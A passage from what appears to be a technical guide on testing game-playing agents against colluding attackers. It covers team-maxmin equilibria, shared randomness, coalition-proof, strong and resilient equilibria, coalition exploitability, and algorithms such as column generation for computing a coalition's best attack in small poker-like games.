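The ratio grows quickly with the size of the team. Suppose there are *n* players, including the adversary, with *m* actions each, and the team scores 1 only if all its members and the adversary pick the same action. If the members share a random plan, they always pick the same action, which matches the adversary's with probability 1/*m*. If they randomise separately, their best strategy is to pick each action equally often, and they all match the adversary with probability 1/*m*ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio is therefore *m*ⁿ⁻². With five attackers, one target agent and three actions per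 player, it is 3⁴, or 81.

No game in which all players simultaneously pick one action each has a higher ratio. To prove this, Basilico and colleagues build separate strategies from the team's best shared plan. The first member plays each action as often as the shared plan would have it do. Each of the other *n* − 2 members picks evenly among the actions that the plan ever assigns to that member. If the shared plan selects a combination of actions with probability *p*, the first member now plays its part with probability at least *p*, and each of the others with probability at least 1/*m*, so the combination still comes up with probability at least *p*/*m*ⁿ⁻². Because no payoff is below 0, the team keeps at least 1/*m*ⁿ⁻² of its value against every adversary.

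In games with successive moves, the ratio can grow with the size of the game tree. In the game with the spy, a team with full communication scores 1 and a team with separate coins scores ¼, so the ratio is 4, which is half the number of ways the game can end. Celli and Gatti show that the ratio can also equal half the number of possible endings in larger games of this kind.

The odd-one-out game has the highest ratio possible for three players with two actions each. The joint payoff of B and C ranges from −1 to 2, so scaling turns the values 0 and 1 into ⅓ and ⅔, and the ratio is 2. Without scaling, calculating the ratio would mean dividing by zero. With a wider scale, from −2 to 2, the ratio would be 1.5. Because the ratio depends on the scale, a tester explaining a result to an operator is better off reporting the difference in the game's own units, which is 1 per round.

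The effects are much smaller in random games. Basilico and colleagues generated 100 games for each of many sizes, with three to five players. With three players, the average ratio settled at about 1.15 as the number of actions grew, and it stayed close to 1 even with five players. Celli and Gatti found the same pattern in random three-player game trees. In trees with about 2,000 endings, full communication was on average worth less than twice as much as a shared plan, although it can be worth more than 45 times as much in the worst case.

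These averages are weak evidence about any particular real game. The rules of a real game may reward players throughout for matching each other, which random payoffs seldom do. Basilico and colleagues found such an exception in a model of firms that compete on price, where coordination seemed to matter more as the number of possible prices grew. If the game is small enough, a tester should compute both values.

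### Who has to commit first

The TME value assumes that the team commits first and that the adversary learns the members' probabilities before choosing its reply. The team can score higher if the adversary has to commit first. In the three-player matching game, the adversary's best choice is then a fair coin. The two members can both pick heads and score ½ without any shared randomness, but they can guarantee only ¼ if they commit first. In the odd-one-out game, B and C average 0 if they commit first and 1 if A does.

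This difference is called the duality gap. A zero-sum game between two single players has no such gap, because by the minimax theorem its value is the same whoever commits first. The theorem requires that each side can mix any two of its strategies. A team whose members flip separate coins cannot mix "both heads" with "both tails", so the theorem does not apply. Farina shows that it applies again once the team can draw a joint plan at random.

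Against a single adversary, a team gains exactly as much from committing last as from shared randomness. An adversary that has to commit first can hold the team to its TMECor value but no lower. The team can reach that value without shared randomness because it already knows the adversary's strategy.

Schulman and Vazirani (2017), in *The Duality Gap for Two-Team Zero-Sum Games*, show how much a team can gain by committing last rather than first when the members of both teams randomize independently. In their example, each member picks 0 or 1. A team whose members all agree beats a team whose members don't, and two divided teams tie. If both teams are unanimous, one wins if their choices match and the other wins if they differ, as in matching pennies. The team that commits first has to be unpredictable, but randomizing independently makes its members likely to disagree. With payoffs from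 −1 to 1, the team that commits last averages ½ when each team has two members and ¾ when each has three. For teams of *k* members, the gap between committing last and first is 2(1 − 2¹⁻ᵏ), and no game with two actions per player has a larger one. With ten members on each team, the gap is 1.996 out of a possible 2.

### Fixed agents and agents that adapt

A developer who releases an agent with a fixed strategy commits before the attackers do. Attackers who can find out that strategy do not need shared randomness, because some deterministic joint plan is a best attack. A random plan's payoff is an average of the payoffs of the deterministic plans it may select, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. This holds even if the agent randomises. For example, "both heads" is enough against an A that tosses a fair coin.

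A tester with a frozen agent can therefore skip the choice between separate and shared coins and look for the best deterministic plan. By the same reasoning, A's safe value, the payoff it can guarantee, is −1 even if B and C have only separate coins, because they can choose their plan after A has chosen its strategy.

The attackers' plan has to be chosen against the particular agent being tested. A tester who attacked with the TMECor strategy, the shared coin, would measure a loss of 1 both for an agent that always picks heads and for one that tosses a coin. With the plan "both tails", the agent that always picks heads loses 2, of which 1 is avoidable. The TMECor value is still useful for measuring the unavoidable part, because it is the amount that even the best possible agent would lose when the team includes everyone else in a zero-sum game.

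An agent that learns during a match can also be fixed in this sense. Suppose A always picks the side that B and C both picked in the previous round. If B and C alternate together between heads and tails, A loses 2 in every round after the first. The tester can treat the whole match as one long game and A's learning rule as a fixed strategy. Some deterministic plan for the whole match is then a best attack.

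Shared randomness matters when the attackers cannot predict how the agent will respond to them, or when someone designs the agent with their strategy in mind. If A's developer studies the lost matches and retrains A to alternate in step with B and C, their old plan earns them nothing. They still take 1 per round from the retrained agent if they share a secret coin, but 0 if they flip separate fair coins. A tester who wants to know whether an agent will hold up after such updates should assume that the attackers share a coin.

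Messages help even against a frozen agent, because they carry information that a plan made in advance cannot contain. If the adversary in the game with the spy is a program that always tosses a fair coin, the best deterministic plan scores ½. If the spy can message both teammates, the team scores 1.

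## When each attacker has its own payoff: strong Nash and coalition-proof equilibria

Colluding poker players who each keep their own chips are in a weaker position than a team that pools its winnings. Each player joins a plan only if they gain from it, and may gain more by breaking the agreement later. Whether a coalition of such attackers forms and lasts depends on whether they can enforce a deal, pay each other or coerce each other. Game theorists have defined different equilibria for these cases.

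Liu and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma with the following payoffs, player 1's first:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 cooperates | 0.6, 0.6 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 defects | 1, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

Defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. The two players could each gain 0.4 by switching to cooperation together, but either could then gain another 0.4 by defecting while the other keeps cooperating.

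### Strong Nash equilibrium: no deal that pays every member

Robert Aumann introduced the strong Nash equilibrium in 1959. It is a list of strategies, one for each player, where no coalition can make all its members strictly better off by changing their strategies while everyone else plays as before. A single player counts as a coalition, so every strong Nash equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium. The group of all players counts too, so no other outcome can be strictly better for everyone.

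In a two-player zero-sum game, every Nash equilibrium is strong because no change can benefit both players. The prisoner's dilemma has no strong Nash equilibrium. Its only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which isn't strong because both players gain if they switch to cooperation together.

Rejecting mutual defection seems too harsh if the players cannot make binding agreements, since either of them would break a deal to cooperate. Moreno and Wooders (1996) argue in *Coalition-Proof Equilibrium* that a deviation like this should not count against mutual defection.

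### Coalition-proof equilibrium: only deals that the members would keep

Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987), in *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, consider players who can discuss their strategies freely but cannot make binding commitments. A deal then matters only if it is self-enforcing. The definition works upwards from the smallest coalitions:

1. Any deviation by a single player is self-enforcing, because there is nobody to betray.
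2. A deviation by a larger coalition is self-enforcing if no smaller group within it has a further self-enforcing deviation that benefits everyone in that smaller group.
3. A list of strategies is a coalition-proof equilibrium if no coalition, including the group of all players, has a self-enforcing deviation that benefits all its members.

With two players, a joint deviation is self-enforcing exactly when it leads to another Nash equilibrium. A Nash equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof exactly when no other Nash equilibrium gives both players a higher payoff. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is coalition-proof by this test.

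With three players, the definition can exclude an equilibrium that everyone prefers. The survey *Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* reproduces an example from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston. Players 1 and 2 each pick X or Y, and player 3 picks L or R. The table lists the payoffs of players 1, 2 and 3 in that order.

| Players 1 and 2 | Player 3 picks L | Player 3 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| Both pick X | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
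| They pick differently | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |
| Both pick Y | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |

It is a Nash equilibrium for players 1 and 2 to choose Y and player 3 to choose L, with payoffs of 0, 0 and 10. But if player 3 stays with L, players 1 and 2 can each gain 1 by switching to X together, which lowers player 3's payoff from 10 to −5. Neither would then go back to Y alone, because a mismatch gives a payoff of −5. Their agreement therefore holds, so the equilibrium is not coalition-proof.

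"Both X, with R" gives players 1, 2 and 3 payoffs of −1, −1 and 5. All three would gain by moving to "both Y, with L", but players 1 and 2 would then betray player 3, who is better off giving up 5 than risking a loss of 15. The equilibrium is therefore coalition-proof. It is not strong, because Aumann's definition counts the three-way move as a valid deviation even if it would not last.

The definition considers betrayal only within the coalition. It leaves out cases where an outsider, possibly the victim, wins over a member with a better offer.

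### k-resilience: one member's gain is enough

Computer scientists who design network protocols often need a stricter standard. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (2006), Abraham, Dolev and colleagues call an equilibrium *k*-resilient if no coalition of up to *k* players can jointly deviate in a way that gives any member a higher payoff, even if other members lose. They note that the others might go along because one player has hijacked their machines, is threatening them, or has promised them a share of the gain.

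Suppose two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose A, 1 and 2 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. "Both A" is a strong Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by switching alone and no joint switch helps both. It is not 2-resilient, because moving both to B raises player 2's payoff from 1 to 2. Player 2 could force that move if it controlled player 1's machine.

Although *k*-resilience is strict, a designer who can choose the rules can achieve it. Abraham and colleagues show this for secret sharing, where *n* players each hold one share of a secret and need all *n* shares to read it. In every round, a trusted mediator hands out new shares, which encode the real secret with probability α and a worthless value otherwise. The players learn which kind of round it was only after exchanging these shares. If anyone withholds a share, the others stop for good.

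Suppose learning the secret is worth 1 to a player if everyone learns it and 3 if only the player's coalition does, and nobody gets anything if it stays hidden. Withholding a share then yields at most 3α on average, so if α is at most ⅓, neither a single player nor even a coalition of all players but one gains by doing so. A smaller α means more worthless rounds, so the process takes longer. Abraham and colleagues also show how the players can replace the mediator with a cryptographic computation, though cheating may then bring a small gain.

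Whether an equilibrium is resilient also depends on whether coalition members can talk during play. *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators* (Abraham, Dolev and Halpern, 2007) presents a four-player game in which one player can pass and earn 1, or try to guess another player's hidden bit. A correct guess earns 5 and a wrong one loses 5. Without messages, a guess earns 0 on average, and no coalition of three can gain by deviating when everyone passes. If one private message reveals the bit, the guess is sure to be correct, and three players can gain by deviating together.

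### Harm to players outside the coalition

All these definitions concern what the deviating players gain. Abraham and colleagues define a separate property, *t*-immunity, which concerns everyone else. Under *t*-immunity, no group of up to *t* players can lower the payoff of anyone outside the group below its equilibrium level, whatever the group does and whatever its motive.

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2008) uses a bargaining example to show that an equilibrium can resist coalitions without being immune. If all the agents stay at the bargaining table, each gets the highest possible payoff, so no coalition of any size can gain by leaving. But a single agent who leaves anyway hurts the others, so the equilibrium is not even 1-immune.

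In the odd-one-out game, the strategy profile in which all three players toss fair coins is 1-immune, since A averages 0 whatever one opponent does, as long as the other keeps tossing a fair coin. The profile is neither 2-immune nor 2-resilient, because two opponents who match each other take 1 per round from A.

A designer would like small coalitions to gain nothing and a few unpredictable players to do no damage. Abraham and colleagues call equilibria with both properties (*k*, *t*)-robust, but such equilibria do not always exist.

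### How the definitions nest

The table orders the definitions by how much it takes to break an equilibrium, starting with the weakest requirement on the players' agreement. Two of the definitions fall between strong Nash and resilience.

| Type of equilibrium | A deviation breaks it if |
|---|---|
| Nash | a single player gains |
| Coalition-proof | every member gains and no subgroup would betray the others |
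| Strong | every member gains |
| Strictly strong | no member loses and at least one gains |
| Sum-strong | the members gain in total |
| Resilient | any member gains, even if others lose |

If coalitions of every size are possible, each row rules out at least as many equilibria as the row above it. A resilient equilibrium is sum-strong, a sum-strong one is strictly strong, and so on down to Nash. This order does not hold if the definitions allow different coalition sizes. For example, a 2-resilient equilibrium may still fail when three players deviate. *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (2024) also describes a version of strong Nash that considers only coalitions of up to *t* players.

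The order also assumes that every row allows the same kinds of strategy. Moreno and Wooders describe two firms that might enter a market with room for only one. Each earns −2 if both enter and 0 if neither does; if only one enters, it earns 1 and the other earns −1. When the firms randomise separately, each deciding whether to enter by tossing a fair coin is a coalition-proof equilibrium, and each averages −½. If the firms can first announce what they intend to do, they avoid some of the clashes and average −5/16. An equilibrium that is coalition-proof when players can't communicate can therefore fail to be coalition-proof when they can.

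### Why such equilibria often do not exist

Every finite game has a Nash equilibrium, but some have no coalition-proof equilibrium. The odd-one-out game has three Nash equilibria (all heads, all tails and fair coins), and none is coalition-proof. B and C can profit by changing their picks together in each case, and neither would then betray the other. Betrayal would reduce a member's payoff from 1 to −2 if the pair had deviated from all heads, and from 0.5 to −0.5 if they had deviated from fair coins.

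Sharing a coin sometimes lets attackers reach an outcome that no coalition can improve on, even when separate coins don't. In a game from Moreno and Wooders, players 1 and 2 each win 1 from player 3 if all three coins match, and each lose 1 to player 3 otherwise. If all three flip separate fair coins, players 1 and 2 average −½ each, which they can raise to 0 by both picking heads. The game has no coalition-proof Nash equilibrium. But if players 1 and 2 share a fair coin, as in a TMECor, they average 0 each and no coalition can improve on that.

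In other games even shared randomness does not help. Liu and colleagues adapt a game from Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston in which three players divide five coins. Each player votes for a ranking of all three. If at least two votes agree, the player ranked first gets 3 coins, the second gets 2 and the third gets none. If all the votes differ, nobody gets anything.

In any agreement that no single player wants to break, the second-best-off player averages at most 2.5 coins and the worst-off at most 5/3, because there are only five coins. These two can both gain by voting together for a ranking that pays them 3 and 2 respectively. The player with 3 coins cannot do better. The player with 2 could only earn a different amount by voting with the outsider, and if that paid more than 2, this player would already have wanted to break the original agreement alone. So for every such agreement, two players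 can gain by breaking it together, and neither then wants to break their new deal.

Moreno and Wooders also found a condition that guarantees a coalition-proof equilibrium. An action is strictly dominated if another action earns its player more whatever the others do. If repeatedly deleting such actions leaves only one outcome, that outcome is coalition-proof. Any deal to reach a different outcome requires a member to play a deleted action, and some member can then gain by breaking the deal. The prisoner's dilemma satisfies this condition, but poker and most other games of interest to a tester probably don't.

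### How hard it is to find out

According to results that Liu and colleagues collect, deciding whether a two-player game has a strong Nash equilibrium is NP-complete, even if the game treats both players alike. A computer can therefore check a proposed answer quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. With three players, the problem is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers.

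The difficulty comes entirely from strategies that randomise, because if each player sticks to one action, a computer can check the outcomes one by one. *On the complexity of strong Nash equilibrium* (Gatti and Rocco, 2013) shows that when players randomise, a strong equilibrium requires the payoffs of all the outcomes that can occur to line up. With two players, the payoff pairs must lie on one straight line. With *n* players, the payoffs must lie on a flat surface of *n* − 1 dimensions. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition because the payoffs in every outcome add up to zero. In most other games, a small change to the payoffs would break it.

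Knowing only that a game has no strong equilibrium is of little use to a tester, because that can be true whether a coalition could gain a penny or take everything.

### Making the largest temptation as small as possible

Liu and colleagues therefore measure how much a coalition can gain and look for the joint strategy that makes this smallest. Let π be a joint strategy, which may use shared randomness, and let *a* be the list of actions drawn from it. A coalition *S* deviates by choosing a fixed list of actions *t* for its members before they learn what π would have them do. Then

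coalition exploitability(π) = max over *S* and *t* of (1/|*S*|) · Σ [ E *uᵢ*(*t*, *a*) − E *uᵢ*(*a*) ].

The sum runs over the members *i* of *S*, |*S*| is the number of members, and E stands for an average. In *uᵢ*(*t*, *a*), the coalition plays *t* and everyone else plays their part of *a*. A minimum average-strong equilibrium is a π that minimizes this quantity. One always exists, because the quantity varies continuously with π and the game is finite. If the minimum is zero or less, π is also sum-strong.

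In the five-coin game, the best agreement is for all three players to vote for the same randomly drawn ranking, which gives each an average of 5/3 coins. No single player can change the result, but any pair can take all five coins, for an average gain of 5/2 − 5/3 = 5/6 per player. No agreement can lower this gain for every pair, because the two worst-off players never average more than 10/3 coins between them.

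In the odd-one-out game, flipping fair coins is a minimum average-strong equilibrium with coalition exploitability 0.5, although A still loses 1 per round to a colluding pair.

### Checking the prisoner's dilemma

Under mutual defection, neither player can gain by deviating alone, but both can gain 0.4 by deviating together, so the coalition exploitability is 0.4. It is also 0.4 under mutual cooperation, because either player can gain by defecting. Liu and colleagues report that the best joint strategy, a fair coin flip between the two outcomes in which one player cooperates and the other defects, lowers the largest average gain to 0.1.

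To check this, let *c* be the probability of mutual cooperation and *d* the probability of mutual defection. Let *q₁* be the probability that only player 1 cooperates, and *q₂* the probability that only player 2 does. Three deviations matter:

- If player 1 always defects, the gain is 0.4*c* + 0.2*q₁*.
- If player 2 always defects, the gain is 0.4*c* + 0.2*q₂*.
- If both always cooperate, the average gain is 0.1(*q₁* + *q₂*) + 0.4*d*.

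With the coin flip, *q₁* and *q₂* are both ½ and all three gains equal 0.1. To see that no other strategy does better, take a weighted average of the three gains, with weights ¼, ¼ and ½. It comes to

0.2*c* + 0.1(*q₁* + *q₂*) + 0.2*d* = 0.1 + 0.1(*c* + *d*),

because the four probabilities add up to 1. This is never below 0.1, and the largest of three numbers cannot be smaller than their weighted average. The result of 0.1 is therefore correct. The coin flip is also the only strategy that achieves it, since *c* and *d* must be zero and *q₁* and *q₂* must be equal.

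The players need a shared coin for this. If each tosses a separate coin, they do best by cooperating half the time, which gives an average gain of 0.15.

The coin flip is not an equilibrium in the usual sense, because each player can gain 0.1 by always defecting. A player who sees the coin before acting and is assigned to cooperate is tempted even more, because cooperating gives an expected payoff of 0 and defecting could give 0.2. So the arrangement needs outside enforcement, although less than mutual cooperation would.

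### The correlator and the deviator

The calculation above is a small case of a general method in which Liu and colleagues treat the search for π as a zero-sum game between two imaginary players. The correlator chooses a joint strategy for everyone in the original game. The deviator chooses a coalition and its deviation. The deviator's payoff is the coalition's average gain, and the correlator loses the same amount. In the prisoner's dilemma, the correlator's best strategy is the coin flip, and the deviator's is to mix the three deviations with probabilities ¼, ¼ and ½. The value of the zero-sum game is then 0.1.

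In a small game, a linear program solves this by minimising *w*, the largest average gain of any coalition. But the program needs a separate probability for every combination of actions, and 30 players with two actions each have over a billion combinations.

For larger games, Liu and colleagues let the correlator and deviator play repeatedly. In each round, both players add random noise to the score each of their options would have earned so far, then choose the option with the highest result. Each player makes only one definite choice per round, so the algorithm never has to store the full list of probabilities. The correlator's average play approaches the optimum, with an error proportional to one over the square root of the number of rounds.

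Finding the best option in each round is still difficult if every player's payoff depends on everyone else. Liu and colleagues represent these dependencies as a graph that links two players if both affect some player's payoff. The graph's treewidth, which measures how far the graph is from a tree, is 1 for a tree and *N* − 1 if all *N* players are linked to each other. On a tree, the algorithm can work through one branch at a time.

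The running time grows roughly like *A* to the power of the treewidth, where *A* is the largest number of actions any player has. Liu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can reduce this base below *A*, assuming a standard conjecture about the difficulty of logic problems. Their proof turns the problem of colouring a graph into a game. Some players choose colours for the graph's points, and each line has its own player, who earns 1 if the line's two ends have different colours. A strategy that minimises what coalitions can gain yields a proper colouring, so finding such a strategy is at least as hard as colouring the graph.

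Even without coalitions, it is NP-hard in large games to find the correlated strategy that minimizes the most any single player can gain by committing to a fixed action in advance. Computers can efficiently find a correlated strategy for which this gain is at most zero, but the minimum may be well below zero.

The method therefore suits games in which each player affects only a few others, such as firms competing in local markets. At a poker table, every player can affect every other's winnings, so the graph doesn't reduce the computation. The running time also grows with the number of permitted coalitions. Thirty players can form more than a billion coalitions, so a tester usually has to limit coalition size. Allowing at most two members leaves 465.

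### What the experiments found

Liu and colleagues compared their method with four standard learning algorithms. In the prisoner's dilemma, all four algorithms ended in mutual defection. In the Stag Hunt, which has a good and a bad equilibrium, the four algorithms settled on the bad one, while Liu and colleagues' method found the good one.

In games with random payoffs, the learned strategies were much more exploitable by coalitions than the optimum, which is further evidence that learning from one-player regrets gives little protection against joint attacks. But the best strategy from which no single player could gain by deviating came close to the optimum. At least in random games, protecting against coalitions seems to require giving up little protection against individuals. In a separate set of larger games, where each player interacted with only some of the others, the learned strategies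 became more exploitable as the games grew, even though only pairs could collude.

### The trade-off between welfare and exploitability

The coin flip in the prisoner's dilemma also raises the players' total payoff from 0.4 to 1.0. Liu and colleagues ask more generally how high the total can go if no single player can gain more than ε by deviating. They call the curve of this maximum total against ε the exploitability welfare frontier.

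For the prisoner's dilemma, the highest total for each ε follows from the gains above. Moving all the probability from mutual defection to the two split outcomes, in equal parts, adds 0.6 to the total and 0.1 to each player's possible gain. Moving it to mutual cooperation instead adds 0.8 to the total but 0.4 to the possible gain, so the total rises less per unit of possible gain. The best policy therefore uses the split outcomes first, and the total rises from 0.4 to 1.0 as ε goes from 0 to 0.1, a rate of 6. After that, only mutual cooperation can raise the total, at a rate of ⅔, until it reaches its maximum of 1.2 at ε = 0.4.

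In every game, the frontier never falls and consists of straight pieces that get flatter. An operator who controls all the agents on a platform could use it to decide how much individual temptation to accept. Liu and colleagues trace the frontier by allowing only two kinds of coalition, single players and the group of all players, and varying the weight on each.

A developer who controls a single agent cannot use these strategies in the same way, because they specify every player's actions. The agent assigned to cooperate in the coin flip earns nothing in that round, and it has no guarantee that the other player will take its turn cooperating next time. For such a developer, coalition exploitability is mainly useful for measuring a given set of strategies.

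### Average, maximum or minimum gain

The average gain is the right measure if the members can make binding payments to each other. Suppose a joint deviation raises one member's payoff by 3 and lowers the other's by 1. Without payments, the second member refuses, so the original strategies can still be a strong Nash equilibrium. If the first member pays the second 2, each gains 1. With binding payments, a coalition can make all its members better off exactly when its total gain is positive.

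If coalition members cannot pay each other, the smallest gain any of them receives is the better measure, because the member who gains least decides whether the deal goes ahead. In the example that gain is −1, so the deal fails. If one member controls the others, the better measure is the largest gain, which is 3 in the example.

The choice of measure can change which strategy looks best. The next table gives the largest gain any coalition can get in the prisoner's dilemma under each measure. A single player's gain is the same under all three.

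| Joint strategy | Average gain | Smallest member's gain | Largest member's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual defection | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Coin flip between the split outcomes | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Mutual cooperation | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The coin flip is best by the first two measures, and mutual cooperation is best by the third. A player who controls both sides can always take 1 by defecting while the other cooperates, so the temptation is smallest when both players earn as much as possible. No strategy can give both players more than 0.6, so the third measure cannot go below 0.4.

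The threat from the Southampton team in the 2004 tournament is visible only in the largest gain by any one member. A helper gave up 3 points per round to gain the leader 2, so even side payments could not have made the deal attractive to both.

Liu and colleagues' method can also minimise the largest gain, or a weighted average if some members matter more than others. Minimising the smallest gain is much harder. Liu and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum closely is NP-hard in games small enough to write out in full, with only one permitted coalition. Checking a given strategy in such a game is still easy, because a linear program finds the deviation that is best for the coalition's least satisfied member. A tester can therefore measure the threat from attackers who cannot pay each other, even if a designer cannot easily find the strategy that minimises it.

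### Which concept suits which threat

A tester should first ask what would stop the attackers from betraying each other. Coalition-proofness suits separately owned agents that can talk but cannot enforce agreements or pay each other. It is also the easiest standard to pass, so a tester should use it only with evidence that members could gain by betraying each other. Programs can be built to keep agreements, as the Southampton helpers were, and agents that meet repeatedly can punish a member that breaks one. In either case strong Nash is the safer test, because it counts every deal that benefits all members, including deals they would break if they could.

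If the attackers can transfer money to each other, including through payments outside the game that its records will not show, the tester should report coalition exploitability with the average gain. If one person may have hijacked the accounts or may secretly own them, resilience is more appropriate, or the maximum gain if the tester wants a number. If a common owner just adds up the winnings, the total gain is a better measure, and the team-maxmin values apply.

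The tester should normally exclude the agent under test from the permitted coalitions. The standard definitions include the coalition of all players, but a deal that benefits everyone, including the agent, is not an attack on the agent. The tester should also state the largest coalition considered and whether coalition members could exchange messages during play.

These tests don't cover attackers who would accept a loss to hurt the agent, or attackers whose aims are unknown. The relevant standard for them is immunity. If an agent is not immune, evaluators should report how much it loses to the coalition's most damaging joint strategy.

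## Computing a coalition's best attack in games small enough to solve

Once a tester has decided what the attackers can share, two computations determine how badly an agent does against them. The first finds the coalition's best response, the joint plan that earns it the most against the agent's fixed strategy. The second finds the TMECor value, the most that the coalition can guarantee against any strategy in the agent's seat. If the coalition includes everyone else in a zero-sum game, then

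avoidable loss = best-response payoff − TMECor value.

This is 2 − 1 = 1 against an agent that always picks heads in the odd-one-out game. Both numbers are hard to compute in games with several moves and private cards, and exact answers exist only for small ones, such as cut-down versions of poker.

### Why private hands make the best response hard

If an agent's strategy is fixed, its moves can be treated as chance events with known probabilities. The coalition then has no opponent and only has to coordinate. Zhang, Farina and Sandholm (2023), in *Team Belief DAG*, recount a short proof that even this is NP-hard. The proof turns a standard logic problem into a game for two partners.

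The logic problem is a list of clauses such as "*x* is true, or *y* is false, or *z* is true", and the task is to choose values for the variables that satisfy as many clauses as possible. In the game, the first partner sees a randomly chosen clause and names one of its variables. The second partner hears only that name and answers "true" or "false". The team wins if the answer satisfies the clause.

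The second partner must give the same answer about *x* whichever clause came up, so its plan is a single set of values for all the variables. The team's best chance of winning equals the largest share of clauses that any set of values can satisfy. A fast program for computing coalition best responses would therefore also solve this logic problem, which no known method solves quickly in every case. Even finding a close approximation is NP-hard.

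Poker partners face the same circular problem. Whether C should call with a queen depends on which cards B would have bet with, and the cards B should bet with depend in turn on what C would do with each card C might hold.

### Card-sharing attackers as an upper bound

The difficulty disappears if the attackers see each other's cards, because they then act as one player who forgets nothing. The tester can find their best response in one backward pass through the game tree:

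1. At each of the coalition's last decisions, list the situations it cannot tell apart, such as the cards the agent might hold. Weight each by how likely chance and the agent's strategy make it.
2. Calculate the average payoff of each action and keep the best.
3. Move back to the previous decision, use the values just found, and repeat until the start of the game.

The coalition knows all of its own choices, so they don't affect the relative weights. This means no later step can change the result of an earlier one. The amount of computation grows only linearly with the size of the tree.

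The most that attackers can win when they share cards is an upper bound on what they can win without sharing, because attackers who see each other's cards can ignore them. If a card-sharing pair can win at most 0.1 chips per hand from an agent, a pair that keeps its cards private cannot win more than that.

The upper bound can be loose. Suppose the logic game has three variables and eight clauses, one for each combination of "true" and "false". Every set of values fails exactly one clause, so the partners win 7/8 of the time, but they would always win if they shared the clause.

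Turning all the cards face up is a different calculation because the agent then sees them too. *Optimal Correlated Equilibria in General-Sum Extensive-Form Games* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2022) solved a model of the last three tricks in bridge, where two defenders play against one declarer. The defenders' value was 0.658 tricks with all cards visible and about 0.573 with hidden hands.

### Column generation

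To find the TMECor value, a program must choose a probability for each of the coalition's joint plans, but there are usually too many to list. Column generation starts with a few plans and adds others only if they improve the coalition's result. The name comes from linear programming, where each plan is a column in a table. The version by Farina and colleagues repeats three steps.

1. **Solve the master linear program.** Let *P₁*, …, *Pₘ* be the plans found so far, and let *U*(*Pₖ*, *y*) be the team's average payoff when it follows *Pₖ* and the adversary plays *y*. Choose probabilities *λₖ* that maximise *v*, subject to *v* ≤ Σ *λₖ* · *U*(*Pₖ*, *y*) for every *y*. The solution also contains *y**, the adversary's best strategy against a team that has only these plans.
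2. **Solve the pricing problem.** Among all possible plans, find the plan *P* that earns the most against *y**. Its reduced cost, *U*(*P*, *y**) − *v*, is how much more it earns than the current mixture guarantees.
3. **Add the plan or stop.** If the reduced cost is positive, add *P* and return to step 1. Otherwise, *v* is the TMECor value.

The stopping rule is sound because the team can guarantee *v*, and no plan, and therefore no mixture of plans, can earn more than *v* against *y**. Since computers round their results, Farina and colleagues stop when the reduced cost falls below 10⁻⁶.

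The loop needs only two rounds to solve the odd-one-out game. Suppose the list starts with "both heads". A replies with heads, so *v* is 0. Against heads, "both tails" earns 2, so its reduced cost is 2 and it joins the list. The master program's solution is now to use each plan half the time, which guarantees 1, and A's best strategy is a fair coin. Against that coin no plan earns more than 1, so the loop stops at the correct value. The loop found "both tails" in one step because the pricing problem changes both attackers' moves together.

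The pricing problem is to find the coalition's best response to *y**. A tester with a fixed agent can therefore run step 2 once, using the agent's strategy in place of *y**, and get the exact best attack.

Zhang, An and Černý (2021), in *Computing Ex Ante Coordinated Team-Maxmin Equilibria in Zero-Sum Multiplayer Extensive-Form Games*, express the stopping rule with two bounds on the value, and the algorithm stops when they meet. The master program gives the lower bound, and the best response to *y** gives the upper bound. A tester who runs out of time before the bounds meet still knows that the value lies between them.

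### Plans in which only one member randomises

Most of the computing time goes into the pricing problem. If every plan is deterministic, the program needs yes-or-no variables for both attackers' moves, and these variables make integer programs slow. Farina and colleagues instead let one attacker randomise within each plan while the other follows fixed instructions, so the program needs yes-or-no variables for only one attacker. They prove that mixtures of these plans cover everything a team with a shared random plan can do.

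The team's chance of reaching a particular ending contains a product of the members' probabilities, which a linear program cannot handle directly. Zhang, An and Černý solve this with simple conditions. Let *d* be 0 or 1 for the member with fixed instructions, let *r* be the other member's probability, and let *w* stand for their product. Then

0 ≤ *w* ≤ *d* and 0 ≤ *r* − *w* ≤ 1 − *d*.

If *d* is 1, these conditions force *w* to equal *r*, and if *d* is 0, they force *w* to be 0. The program also rules out many false candidates early by using the fact that the probabilities of the actions at a decision sum to the probability of reaching it. Zhang, An and Černý's method took 5 seconds on a ten-card poker game, while column generation with an older best-response program took 3,541 seconds.

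Farina and colleagues save more time by first solving the pricing problem without requiring whole numbers. If the solution is a valid plan, they skip the slow integer search. They also start the list with plans from self-play in which each team member tries to maximise the team's joint winnings. This is faster than starting from scratch, but self-play alone does much worse than the full method. In one version of Leduc poker, the best mixture of plans from 10,000 rounds of self-play guaranteed the team 0.125 chips per hand, while the optimum is 0.293.

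### The team as one coordinator

*Team Belief DAG* instead models the attackers as following an imaginary coordinator who sees only what both of them see, such as bets and public cards. Before each move, the coordinator issues a prescription that covers every hand the member might hold, for instance "bet with a king, otherwise check". The member looks at its card and follows the prescription. If it checks, the coordinator knows that it doesn't hold a king.

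The situations that remain possible form the coordinator's belief. The coordinator never sees a private hand but remembers everything public, so the team again behaves like a single player with perfect memory. The attackers don't need an actual coordinator during play, because they can agree on the prescriptions beforehand.

The method builds a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links without loops, with one point for each belief. It saves space by merging histories that lead to the same belief. For Leduc poker with nine cards, the two sides' graphs have fewer than 25,000 points in total, compared with 1.69 million in an earlier construction that kept such histories separate.

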